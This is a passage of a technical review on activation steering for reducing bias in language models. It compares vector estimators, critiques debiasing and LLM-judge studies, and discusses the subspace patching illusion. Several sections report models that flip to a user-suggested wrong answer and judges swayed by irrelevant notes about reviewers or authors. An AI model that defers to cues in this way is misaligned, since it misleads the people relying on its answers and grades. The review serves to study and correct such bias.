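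The wording around the examples also affects the estimated direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared seven types of prompt for extracting vectors from Llama-2-7B-Chat, using datasets about 36 behaviours. For the same behaviour, different prompt types produced vectors that pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify one vector as the model's representation of the behaviour.

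Researchers usually try many layers and keep the best, so the vector's meaning depends partly on how they define "best". Cyberey and colleagues chose the layer where the sign of the projection disagreed least with the sign of s. This favours layers near the output, such as layer 37 of 40 in Llama-2-13B. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, chose the layer where their intervention gave the most correct answers on 2,200 questions from the BBQ bias benchmark. That layer was between layers 13 and 15 in all six of their models. Their criterion favours whatever produces BBQ's correct answers, and for many BBQ questions the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information.

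### Five estimators

Let μ_A and μ_B be the average activations of the two groups, let δ = μ_A − μ_B, and let C be the within-group covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how much the coordinates vary together.

| Estimator | Vector | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | δ = μ_A − μ_B | The average squared error when moving each B activation to its A partner |
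| Logistic regression | The w that minimises the average of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·h − b)) and y is 1 for group A and 0 for B | The probability given to the correct labels |
| Linear discriminant analysis | C⁻¹δ | The gap between groups relative to the spread within them |
| Principal components | The unit vector v along which the activations, or the differences h_A − h_B within pairs, vary most | Variance |
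| Gradient descent | The v that minimises −log P(desired text) when h + v replaces h | The probability of the desired text |

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the difference of means is the best single vector for turning one kind of activation into the other, as measured by squared error. The proof uses the fact that the mean of a set of points has the smallest average squared distance to them. The difference of means is therefore optimal for reproducing the whole contrast, including anything in it that isn't the concept. It may also average over pairs whose differences point in different directions. In Braun's experiments, steering was more reliable when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, which is easy to check before using a vector.

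Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis often give similar directions. With enough data, they give the same direction if the activations in each group are normally distributed with the same covariance, as *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) notes.

Principal components carry the most obvious risk, because the direction with the most variance may be unrelated to the groups. Im and Li point out that if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the differences would have no variance and the method would fail on the easiest case. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering, has a variant that avoids this by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both members. The method also leaves the sign of the vector undetermined, so the package checks which group has the higher average projection and flips the vector if needed. The sign doesn't affect ablation,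 but steering with the wrong sign would increase the bias.

Gradient descent doesn't need a contrast, only examples of the desired output, and any vector that makes those outputs more likely will do. (Distributed alignment search also trains a direction by gradient descent, but on activations swapped between inputs.)

### Why the best classifier need not point along the concept

Suppose that two groups of equal size differ by 2 on the first axis and not at all on the second, so δ = (2, 0). Within each group both axes have variance 1 and covariance 0.8, which means they tend to rise and fall together:

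C = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

C⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]

C⁻¹δ = (5.56, −4.44), or (0.78, −0.62) at unit length

The discriminant direction puts a large weight on the second axis, where the groups don't differ, because the two axes share noise. When a text has an unusually high value on the first axis, its value on the second helps show whether this is due to its group or to the shared noise. Subtracting part of the second value from the first cancels much of that noise.

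The next table compares three estimators on this example, with normally distributed noise. Separation is the gap between the groups along the direction, divided by the standard deviation within a group. The last column gives the difference between the group averages after ablation.

| Estimator | Direction | Separation | Accuracy | Gap left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 84% | (0, 0) |
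| Linear discriminant analysis | (0.78, −0.62) | 3.3 | 95% | (0.78, 0.98) |
| Top principal component of all activations | (0.87, 0.48) | 1.4 | 75% | (0.47, −0.85) |

The most accurate classifier produces the worst edit, which leaves more than a third of the original gap on the first axis and creates a new gap on the second.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found the same trade-off in image models in *Navigating Neural Space*. They added artefacts such as timestamps to medical images, so they could measure how the activations moved when an artefact appeared. In every convolutional layer of the network they examined, a linear classifier separated the images better, but the difference of means pointed more closely along that movement. They explain this with a distinction from brain imaging between filters and patterns. A filter is the best way to read a signal from noisy measurements, and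 a pattern is how the signal shows up in them. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern. In the example, C × (0.78, −0.62) gives about (0.28, 0), which lies along the first axis again.

The difference of means worked here because the groups differed only in the concept, so it isn't the safer choice in general. In the earlier example, the formal letterhead was more common in one group, and the difference of means leaned towards it, at (0.78, 0.62). If we add noise with variance 0.01 to the attribute axis of that example, linear discriminant analysis gives (1.00, 0.02) and almost ignores the letterhead, because the letterhead is a less reliable sign of the group than the attribute. If the noise has variance 1, the attribute is less reliable, and the result is mostly letterhead, at (0.41, 0.91). So a classifier can correct a flawed contrast or make it worse, depending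 on how noisy the concept is.

### Probing first, then steering

Many debiasing papers, including *FairSteer*, train a classifier to show that bias is present in the activations, then steer with a difference of means. Li and colleagues trained *FairSteer*'s classifier on the last-token activation to predict whether a model would give the stereotyped or the neutral answer to a BBQ question. Validation accuracy exceeded 90% in the middle layers, which they take as evidence that fairness-related concepts are linearly separable. But a classifier could do equally well by detecting whether the model is about to name a person or answer "Unknown".

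Their steering vector comes from different data. They took 110 BBQ questions, ten from each of eleven bias categories, and appended the letter of either the unbiased or the biased answer. The vector is the average difference in activations at that letter between the two versions. They add the vector only when the classifier detects bias.

On BBQ, this raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 71% to 90%. When the researchers added the vector to every question without consulting the classifier, accuracy fell to 62%. Mistral-7B went from 62% to 73% with the classifier and to 60% without it. A vector that represented bias should do little harm on questions where the model wasn't biased. A vector that pushed the model towards answering "Unknown" would lower accuracy on such questions, because many BBQ questions contain the answer. The classifier's contribution may also be overstated, since its training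 data came from the same 58,492 questions that the researchers used for the evaluation.

Some results fit the "Unknown" reading less well. When Llama-2-13B continued texts about social groups, with no answer options, the intervention lowered GPT-4's rating of the stereotyping from 23.4 to 19.8 out of 100. In Vicuna-13B, the rating fell from 20.3 to 14.2. The vector probably contains something besides a push towards one answer, although these effects are much smaller than those on BBQ.

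In *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation*, Dubey (2025) applied a simpler version to GPT-2 Large, using 70 neutral sentences, such as "The engineer solved the problem efficiently", and 70 biased ones, such as "Women are too emotional to be CEOs". A classifier's test accuracy rose from 83% at layer 5 to 98% at layer 15 and 100% at layer 16, so Dubey took the steering vector from layer 16. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 42 sentences, in which case the classifier got only one more sentence right at layer 16 than at layer 15.

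Dubey concludes that the model represents bias in a fairly straightforward way. But a classifier could also use other differences between the two example sentences, such as their tense, their tone, and whether they generalise about a group. The evidence for steering is three completions. In one, the model continued "Men should always be the ones who" with a remark that "the women should always allow the men to start", which is hardly less stereotyped than the original.

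### Detecting a concept and steering with it

The largest comparison of estimators comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*. They took 500 concepts, had a language model write 144 training examples for each, and estimated vectors at two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, where 0.5 is chance. To test steering, they added the vector while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each reply separate grades from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. A low grade on any of these sharply lowered the overall score.

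| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent on desired text | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Top principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 | – |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

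The classifier and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each method and concept, so poor scaling is unlikely to explain the gap. The worked example suggests that the gap might arise because a classifier's vector can include directions that help detect the concept but don't express it. Im and Li found a similar ranking on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model. For corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), accuracy was 90% with the difference of means, 82% with a classifier and 68% with principal components of the differences.

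The choice of layer also affected steering more than detection. In the larger Gemma model, the difference of means detected concepts about as well at layer 31 as at layer 20 (0.921 against 0.955), but its steering score was half as high (0.158 against 0.322). Choosing a layer by classifier performance, as Dubey did, can therefore give a poor layer for steering.

The word-count result is a reason for caution about detection scores in general. A method that did not use the model's activations scored 0.914, because texts written by a language model to express a concept tend to repeat certain words. Dubey's sentences are also synthetic, and the paper reports no word-count baseline, so a perfect score for "bias" could reflect little more than the vocabulary of biased sentences.

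The steering scores apply less directly to debiasing. Wu and colleagues tested whether a vector can make a model bring up a concept, whereas debiasing is meant to stop a model from using one. The best vector for adding a concept may not be the best one to ablate.

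## Testing whether the direction changes biased decisions

A direction can predict a bias accurately without influencing it. To test for influence, researchers change the activations along the direction while the model runs and check whether the model's decisions change.

### The minimum test

Suppose a language model grades a set of answers and gives them 5.8 out of 10 on average. When each answer carries a note that most reviewers disliked it, the average falls to 4.3. A researcher has estimated a vector for this bias from a separate set of answers. A minimum test would have five parts:

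1. Add the vector while the model grades the answers without the note. The average should fall to about 4.3.
2. Subtract the vector while the model grades the answers with the note. The average should rise to about 5.8.
3. Repeat both steps with random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and token positions. The scores should hardly move.
4. Repeat both steps with a vector for a different bias. The scores should move less than they did with the right vector.
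5. At every setting, count how many outputs are still usable, and check the model's accuracy on tasks where the bias plays no part.

Subtracting the direction provides only weak evidence on its own, because an intervention that damages the model may also stop the note from affecting its decision. Adding it is a stronger test, since damage wouldn't usually produce the same error as the note.

Random vectors are a weak control. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, along any given direction. Adding a random vector of length 64 therefore moves the activation by only about 1 along whatever direction the model uses to produce its score. An estimated vector points in a direction along which real activations differ, so it is more likely to have some effect, whatever it represents. A stricter control is a vector estimated from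 the same texts with shuffled labels. A vector for a different bias is also a stricter control than a random one, because it comes from the same kind of contrast.

The number of random vectors also matters. If the estimated vector were no better than random, it would still have a 1 in 6 chance of beating all of them if there were five, but only a 1 in 101 chance if there were a hundred.

### Moving a judge's scores both ways

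Xu and colleagues ran most of this test on models that grade text. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects including mathematics, medicine and social stereotypes, and collected answers from six models. They altered every answer with seven cues, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and had seven models grade the results. The table shows how the average score Llama-3.1-8B gave changed from its baseline of 5.84.

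| Cue | Unfavourable version | Change | Favourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinion | Note that most disliked the answer | −1.56 | Note that most liked it | −0.46 |
| Author's identity | "A known extremist" | −0.94 | "An LGBTQ+ advocate" | −0.19 |
| Citations | "Citation needed" markers | −0.79 | Invented reference | +0.02 |
| Length | Shorter wording | −0.60 | Longer wording | +0.16 |
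| Revision | Note that nobody reviewed the answer | −0.57 | Note that someone carefully revised it | +0.77 |
| Source | "GPT-2:" | −0.38 | "GPT-4:" | +0.01 |
| Tone | Emotional wording | −0.07 | Scholarly wording | +0.17 |

All seven judges penalised the unfavourable versions, by 0.36 points on average for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Graduate students rated the altered and unaltered answers as equally good for the six cues they checked, but they saw both versions side by side, while each judge saw only one. A judge that can't tell whether an answer is correct might have some reason to give weight to earlier reviewers.

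To estimate the vectors, Xu and colleagues recorded activations at the last token and kept only the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points. They tried six estimators. Three summarised the within-pair changes in activation by their mean, geometric median (which is less sensitive to outliers) or top principal component. The other three were classifiers that separated unaltered answers from altered answers whose scores had shifted strongly: linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression and a support vector machine. At layer 25, the cosine similarity between vectors was at least 0.91 within each family of estimators and 0.55 to 0.65 between the families.

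A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. The two families' vectors are therefore far closer than chance in 4,096 dimensions, but still clearly different. Xu and colleagues treat the overlap as evidence of a common axis because the two families optimise different things. However, both families contrast altered with unaltered text, so any side effect of the alteration would also appear in both families' vectors.

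The steering results are all for Llama-3.1-8B. For each bias, the researchers searched for the steering strength that moved scores the most while keeping at least 93% of outputs valid and preserving the original ranking of the answers at least as well as the cue did. They measured the change with the Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores, which equals the average change in points if all the scores move in the same direction.

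| Bias | Cue in the text | Its own vector | Other biases' vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinion | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Each vector moved scores far more than random vectors did, so general disruption is a poor explanation for the change. But the researchers drew only five random vectors per bias. Their p-values, all below one in a billion, come from comparing scores across answers, so they don't measure how unusual each vector's effect is among possible directions.

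The swapped vectors are more informative. A vector for the wrong bias moved scores less than half as much as the right one, which suggests that each vector contains something specific to its bias. But the right vector moved scores about twice as far as the real cue did, and the wrong vectors still had 72% to 91% of the real cue's effect. The citation row is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the 1.62 comes from a classifier vector, while the swapped vectors are principal components. The best principal component for citations reached only 0.84, not much above 0.71. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases share some directions and also have their own, but the shared part could simply be a push towards low scores.

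For three of the four biases in the table, the strongest effect came from the model's last layer. Little computation remains after that layer, so it is more plausible that a vector there makes the token "3" more likely than "6" without representing anything about reviewers or authors. The results from earlier layers are better evidence of an interpretable concept. For reviewers' opinion, a classifier vector at layer 15 moved scores by 1.74, close to the cue's own effect. It did so with a strength of 5.7 instead of 75.75, and every output was valid. However, the published random and swapped controls cover only the strongest settings, not this one.

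Subtracting the vector also worked, but only partly. On answers whose scores the cue had lowered by at least two points, subtraction closed 62% of the gap for citations, 61% for reviewers' opinion and 52% for revision. When the researchers estimated the vector on one set of answers and tested it on another, these figures fell to 54%, 51% and 45%. Asking a language model to rewrite the answers neutrally closed only 9% to 15% of the gap.

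The best settings for adding and subtracting used different layers and, for revision, different estimators, so these are not quite the same vectors in reverse. The measure is also lenient because it compares whole sets of scores. All the answers in this test had lost points, so a vector that raised every score would close much of the gap without removing the cue's influence.

Xu and colleagues claim no more than that the direction is sufficient to move the scores.

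### The vector may partly mark the inserted text

Five of the seven cues add a label, note or citation to the answer and leave its original wording unchanged. A vector that separates altered from unaltered answers could therefore partly encode whether text was added.

Some of the results support this objection. A note that most reviewers liked the answer lowered the score by 0.46, so the mere presence of a note may lower scores. This can't be true of every note, because the one about careful revision raised them. When Xu and colleagues mapped the activations in two dimensions, most of the altered answers lay far from the unaltered ones, whether the cue was favourable or unfavourable.

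They also trained predictors on the activations, with features that included projections onto the bias vectors. These predictors were better at telling altered answers from unaltered ones (AUROC 0.97) than at predicting which answers would unfairly lose at least one point (AUROC 0.84). A simpler linear predictor that used only the projections had an AUROC of 0.82 on three benchmarks not used to train it.

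Even 0.82 is hard to interpret. Notes about reviewers took 1.56 points off an answer on average, while emotional wording took off 0.07, so a predictor that detected only which cue was present could predict fairly well which answers would lose points. The comparison with text also favours the activations, because GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.62 on the unseen benchmarks by reading only the answer, was not trained for the task. A simple text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline.

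Ending every unaltered answer with a neutral note, such as "this response arrived on Tuesday", would largely remove this problem.

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) studied a judge bias that occurs without inserted text. Swapping the order of the two answers being compared changed 31% to 50% of the judges' verdicts. A linear classifier, given the activation just before the first verdict, predicted which verdicts would change with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85 across four judges. This was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than a baseline that combined the judge's stated confidence, the scores it gave the two verdict tokens, the lengths of the answers and its choice. Shaik and colleagues didn't steer the judges, and they present the result only as evidence of prediction. Steering along a vector estimated from such cases would be a cleaner causal test than steering with cases that contain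 inserted notes.

### Comparing answers that flipped with answers that held

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares two sets of answers, both given with the cue present. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, three of whom also wrote *Many Biases, One Circuit*, took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly without a cue and asked them again with one. An answer "flipped" if the model switched to the wrong option that the cue suggested, and "resisted" if it stayed correct. For each bias and dataset, the vector is the difference between the mean activations for flipped and resisted answers, scaled to length one. The activations come from the last token and are concatenated across all layers.

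The seven cues were a user's suggested answer, an irrelevant argument for a wrong option, a true but irrelevant remark about a wrong option, a made-up earlier reply from the model, and three kinds of misleading worked examples. The researchers tested chat versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and asked them to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

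The detection test used the average of the vectors from three datasets to separate flipped from resisted answers in a fourth. The average AUROC ranged from 0.69 for Mistral to 0.82 for Qwen. It was highest for suggested answers, at 0.76 to 0.88. All 116 combinations of bias, dataset and model beat the random baseline.

They then subtracted the vector at the last token in every layer. For each model, they chose the strength that corrected the largest number of flipped answers while keeping at least 90% of the resisted answers correct. The random rates in the table are calculated from the ratios they report.

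| Model | Flipped answers corrected | Corrected by a random vector | Resisted answers still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.1% | 4.7% | 94.8% |
| OLMo | 15.7% | 1.6% | 92.8% |
| Gemma | 14.6% | 1.1% | 97.7% |
| Mistral | 13.2% | 1.5% | 90.4% |
| Llama | 7.4% | 0.2% | 96.4% |

The effect is specific to the vector, but the benefit is smaller than the first column suggests. Qwen had about 3,700 flipped answers and 11,900 resisted ones. At these average rates, the intervention would correct about 740 of the flipped answers and spoil about 620 of the resisted ones. For Mistral, it would correct about 740 and spoil about 540. On the same questions without a cue, accuracy was 94% to 98% under the vector, compared with 99% under a random vector.

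Subtracting the vector lowered the probability of the suggested answer by up to 42 percentage points, while adding it raised that probability by at most 7. If the models already chose the suggested answer often, there was little room for an increase, which may explain part of the difference. The effect of adding the vector to a prompt with no cue is also harder to interpret here than with a judge, because the prompt contains no suggested answer for the model to follow.

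### Letters, difficult questions and chat training

The vector might favour particular letters, since the suggested and correct letters weren't evenly distributed. Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it from samples in which each letter was equally common. The average AUROC changed by at most 0.041 in any model, and the average cosine similarity between the new and old vectors was 0.72 to 0.91. Favouring particular letters therefore can't explain most of the result.

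It is harder to rule out that the vector represents uncertainty about difficult questions. To check this, the researchers gave base models the same prompts, labelled the prompts by whether the chat model had flipped, and tested whether each base model's activations could separate the two groups. They then repeated the test without the cue. In four families, the AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.09 higher with the cue than without it. Without the cue, it was close to 0.5 for most biases, so the questions alone predicted little in base models.

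But the chat models are the ones whose decisions flip, and they may represent their own uncertainty differently from their base models. Running the same check on the chat models' activations would be more informative. Since the paired prompts already exist, one could also subtract the same difference measured without the cue, as suggested earlier.

The base models also rarely flipped. Llama's base model flipped on 11 pairs of prompts, compared with about 5,950 for its chat model. Raw counts exaggerate the difference for some models because the base models gave fewer usable correct answers to begin with. Among usable pairs, Mistral's base model still flipped far less often than its chat model (7% versus 50%). Only Qwen's base model flipped more often than its chat model.

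OLMo's developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, so the researchers could see when the change happened. The flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after the first stage of chat training, in which the model learns from example conversations. The vectors from that stage had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with the final ones. In OLMo, at least, the direction mostly formed as the model learned to act as an assistant. This is consistent with the vector representing a tendency to defer to the user or to the conversation, but doesn't prove that it does.

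### Different vectors with similar effects

If one general tendency to follow the prompt caused all seven biases, their vectors should be similar. In Qwen, four of the vectors were similar, with pairwise cosines of 0.72 to 0.85. In Llama, only one of the six pairs among those four biases had a cosine above 0.10. Llama's vectors for a user's suggestion and for a made-up earlier reply pointed partly in opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.25, although both cues show the model an answer it could repeat. In every case tested on Llama and Qwen, a vector pooled from the other biases was also worse at detecting flips than the bias's own vector.

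At stronger steering settings, a bias's own vector corrected 29.2% of flipped answers in Llama, another bias's vector corrected 21.9%, and a random vector corrected 0.8%. In Qwen, the figures were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%. Another bias's vector was therefore about three quarters as effective as the bias's own, even in Llama, where the vectors had little in common.

The average cosine between Llama vectors from different biases was 0.07. If all of this came from one shared direction, each vector would have a cosine of √0.07, or about 0.26, with that direction. A random vector with the same 131,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.003 with it. The shared direction could therefore produce much of the vectors' effect despite being a small part of each one. It might represent deference or favour whichever answer the model would have given without the cue.

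Gupta and colleagues conclude that the biases remain distinct because each vector works best on its own bias. That seems right for detection, but in steering, the part of the effect shared across biases looks larger than the part specific to each one.

### What a small correction leaves unexplained

Subtracting the vector left 80% to 93% of the flipped answers wrong, partly because the researchers limited side effects by requiring 90% of the resisted answers to stay correct. Increasing the strength fivefold raised Llama's correction rate from 7.4% to 29.2%, but this violated the requirement and still left most of the flipped answers wrong.

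One explanation is that the vector contributes a little to every flip. Subtracting it would then correct only the cases where the right answer was already nearly as probable as the suggested one. Another is that it contributes a lot to a few flips, and other mechanisms cause the rest. For example, later layers could copy the suggested letter from the hint along directions that differ for each letter, which a single vector for all letters would not capture.

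To distinguish these explanations, we could measure how far the intervention moves the log-odds of the right answer against the suggested one on each question. The share of corrected answers can't distinguish them, because it counts only the questions where the model's top choice changed. Similar shifts in log-odds on every question would suggest a small general influence, while large shifts on a few questions would suggest several mechanisms.

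The close-call explanation also fits experiments by Yu and colleagues, in which a vector built from correct and wrong answers mainly strengthened answers that were already probable. The debiasing direction comes from the same kind of contrast, because flipped answers are wrong and resisted answers are right by definition. If the direction only strengthens the runner-up answer, it should correct ordinary mistakes that involve no cue about as well as it corrects biased ones.

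### When bias falls to zero

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported much larger effects in *CogBias*. They studied four families of bias: judgement (such as the influence of an irrelevant number), information processing (such as preferring whichever of two options comes first), social stereotypes, and response habits (such as choosing the first answer in a survey). In a first search over layers and steering strengths, steering reduced the bias score to zero for all four families in both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. It worked best at layer 10 of 80 in Llama and layer 0 in Qwen.

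Layer 0 is an unlikely place to find a representation of a bias such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, because the model has barely begun to combine information across the text. In another experiment, the researchers trained classifiers to separate biased prompts from prompts with a debiasing instruction. Accuracy exceeded 99% even at layer 0, which they took as a warning sign, and they concluded that the classifiers were detecting the instruction.

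They then rewrote the prompts so that both versions discussed the same mental shortcut, one recommending it and the other warning against it. Average accuracy stayed between 94% and 99.8%, depending on the family. But the labels still depended on the prompt's wording, not on whether the model gave a biased answer, so the vectors may represent the advice instead of the bias.

The intervention also reduced accuracy on ten questions as easy as naming the capital of France. Accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5, and to 0% at strengths of 1 and above. The settings that eliminated bias used strengths of 3 to 8. The bias score is the share of replies that count as biased, so a reply that names no option may count as unbiased. A model that no longer gives usable answers could therefore score zero.

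At milder settings, steering lowered bias by 26% to 32%. Huang and colleagues also tested capability on 25 benchmarks. They tested Llama at a strength of 0.1 and found almost no loss, but that strength lowered its bias by only 5% to 9%. Larger reductions required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. For judgement biases, Qwen required a strength of 2.2 at layer 0, and its average benchmark score fell by 19 percentage points. Its score on MedQA, a medical exam, fell by 50.5 points.

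The random control is more thorough than in the other two studies, with 100 random vectors at a strength of 1.5. The table shows the average change in the bias score.

| Bias family | Llama, estimated | Llama, random | Qwen, estimated | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
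| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

None of the eight differences is statistically significant, and random vectors did slightly better in three cases. Vectors orthogonal to the estimated ones also worked about as well. Vectors from another family of biases lowered the score by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.14 for vectors from the right family.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this fits a general disturbance of the model. They still argue that the estimated vectors capture something relevant to bias because these vectors did 1.6% better overall, which is thin evidence. They also found that bias fell at similar rates in the two models as the strength increased, although the models' vectors were nearly orthogonal, and they suggest that the models share a functional organisation. But if almost any push lowers the bias score, and a stronger push lowers it more, the two curves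 would look similar even without a shared organisation.

### The readings that survive

When a vector passes all five parts of the minimum test, general damage and mere correlation between the vector and the bias are both unlikely explanations for its effect. *CogBias* fails both the random and the swapped controls, so its results are weak evidence of what its vectors represent. Xu's and Gupta's vectors clearly influence decisions.

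But a vector that only made low numbers more likely could also pass the test on a judge. Adding it would lower scores and subtracting it would raise them. Random vectors would have little effect, and the outputs would remain valid. A vector for another bias might have a smaller effect because it made low numbers only slightly more likely. Asking the judge to rate how bad each answer is could reveal such a vector, because a high number would then be unfavourable. A vector that represents reviewers' disapproval should now raise the number, while one that only makes low numbers more likely would still lower it.

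A vector that mixes several concepts can also pass a causal test. The vector in the earlier letterhead example leaned towards the letterhead, but adding it would still shift the protected attribute by 0.78 per unit of strength, which could change any decision that depends on the attribute. The test would confirm this effect but wouldn't show that much of the vector is letterhead. Similarly, a vector meant to represent race in hiring decisions could pass if it contained race, social class or both. Any vector could also pass by acting through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

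For judges, the main alternatives to the view that the direction represents the cue's meaning are that it pushes the judge towards low scores or that it marks inserted text. Gupta's contrast and letter control make the corresponding explanations of flipped answers much less likely, but the vector could still represent deference, uncertainty or a general preference for the runner-up answer.

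## Why an effective direction may not be one the model uses

An edit can change a model's decision by activating units that are normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this the subspace patching illusion and illustrates it with a network small enough to check by hand.

### A toy network

The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output gets x from h₃. The value h₁ also equals x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The value h₂ has a large weight but is always zero.

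Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't include h₃ at all. Swapping in the component along v from another input x′ gives

h + ((h′ − h)·v)v = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output becomes 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The network behaves exactly as if its input had been x′, although h₃ still holds x. The swap works because h₁ differs between the two inputs, which changes the projection onto v, and the edit spreads that change onto h₂, which affects the output.

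Ablation, the more usual edit in debiasing, goes wrong in the same way. The table uses x = 1 and x′ = 5.

| Edit | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swap h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Swap along v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Ablate h₃ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Ablate v | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

If x stood for a candidate's race, ablating v would completely remove the effect of race on the decision without changing h₃, the value the network uses. The ablation pushes h₂ to a value it never normally takes, which cancels h₃. A probe wouldn't reveal the problem, because the projection onto v is x/√2, which tracks x perfectly.

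Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary", and to do so it tracks which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction carrying this information, training the direction until swapping the component along it produced the desired answers. They searched both the residual stream after a middle layer and the inside of that layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values don't affect any later computation.

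In the next table, "preference lost" is the average percentage by which the swap reduced the model's log-odds for the right name. When it is above 100%, the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What the researchers swapped | MLP: preference lost | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: preference lost | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
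| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Inside the MLP, swapping one direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, but most of that effect vanished once the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read. No part of the residual stream is unreadable to every later component, so there they removed the part that three attention heads central to the task couldn't read. In the residual stream, swapping the whole activation, the full direction, or only the remaining part of the direction had similar effects. The researchers also found an effective direction inside the MLP after replacing its weights with random matrices. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the search must have created the variable that this direction encodes.

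### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that these cases are normal for distributed representations. Several of these researchers helped develop distributed alignment search.

The reply's main argument is that h₃, which everyone agrees is the right direction in the toy network, fails the test of removing the disconnected part. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the only part of (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part keeps just 20% of the effect. The same calculation for v gives 40%, so the test rates the wrong direction above the right one. If the remaining parts are rescaled to length one, both directions become the same unit vector, (0, 0.89, 0.45), and keep their full effect, although a footnote in the reply says that rescaling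 would make h₃ look even worse. With or without rescaling, the test can't pick out the right direction here. This is an extreme case, since the toy network has only one output, but it means that a drop in effect doesn't prove an illusion.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result weak. They read a 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find anything, and point out that a model could lose half its preference by going from 50.5% to about 50.25% confidence. Makelov and colleagues had argued that losing half the preference matters because several components often do the same task, and three components with this effect would together change the answer. The two groups agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got flip rates of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream.

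The main disagreement is about signals that cancel. Let p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The toy network's output is then √2p − √2q + h₃, which on any ordinary input equals x − x + x. Described this way, the network contains two further copies of x that cancel on ordinary inputs, and swapping along v changes one copy but not the other. Makelov and colleagues concede that the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary in the toy network. They think cancelling copies are unlikely in real models, because their account predicts an effective direction in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part.

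If the two copies behaved differently on some input without any intervention, that would support Wu and colleagues, because the pathway would then affect the model's behaviour in ordinary use. If no such input exists, "the model uses this direction" is at best a claim about the edited model.

### Planting a pathway to see who finds it

Liu and Chen (2026) had no known right answer to check against, so in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* they added hidden pathways to four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt and switch on only when an edit pushes later activations out of their usual range. The researchers can turn the pathways off, so they know exactly which edits depend on them. In one of their two tasks, which was about gender, the model should choose "he" over "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

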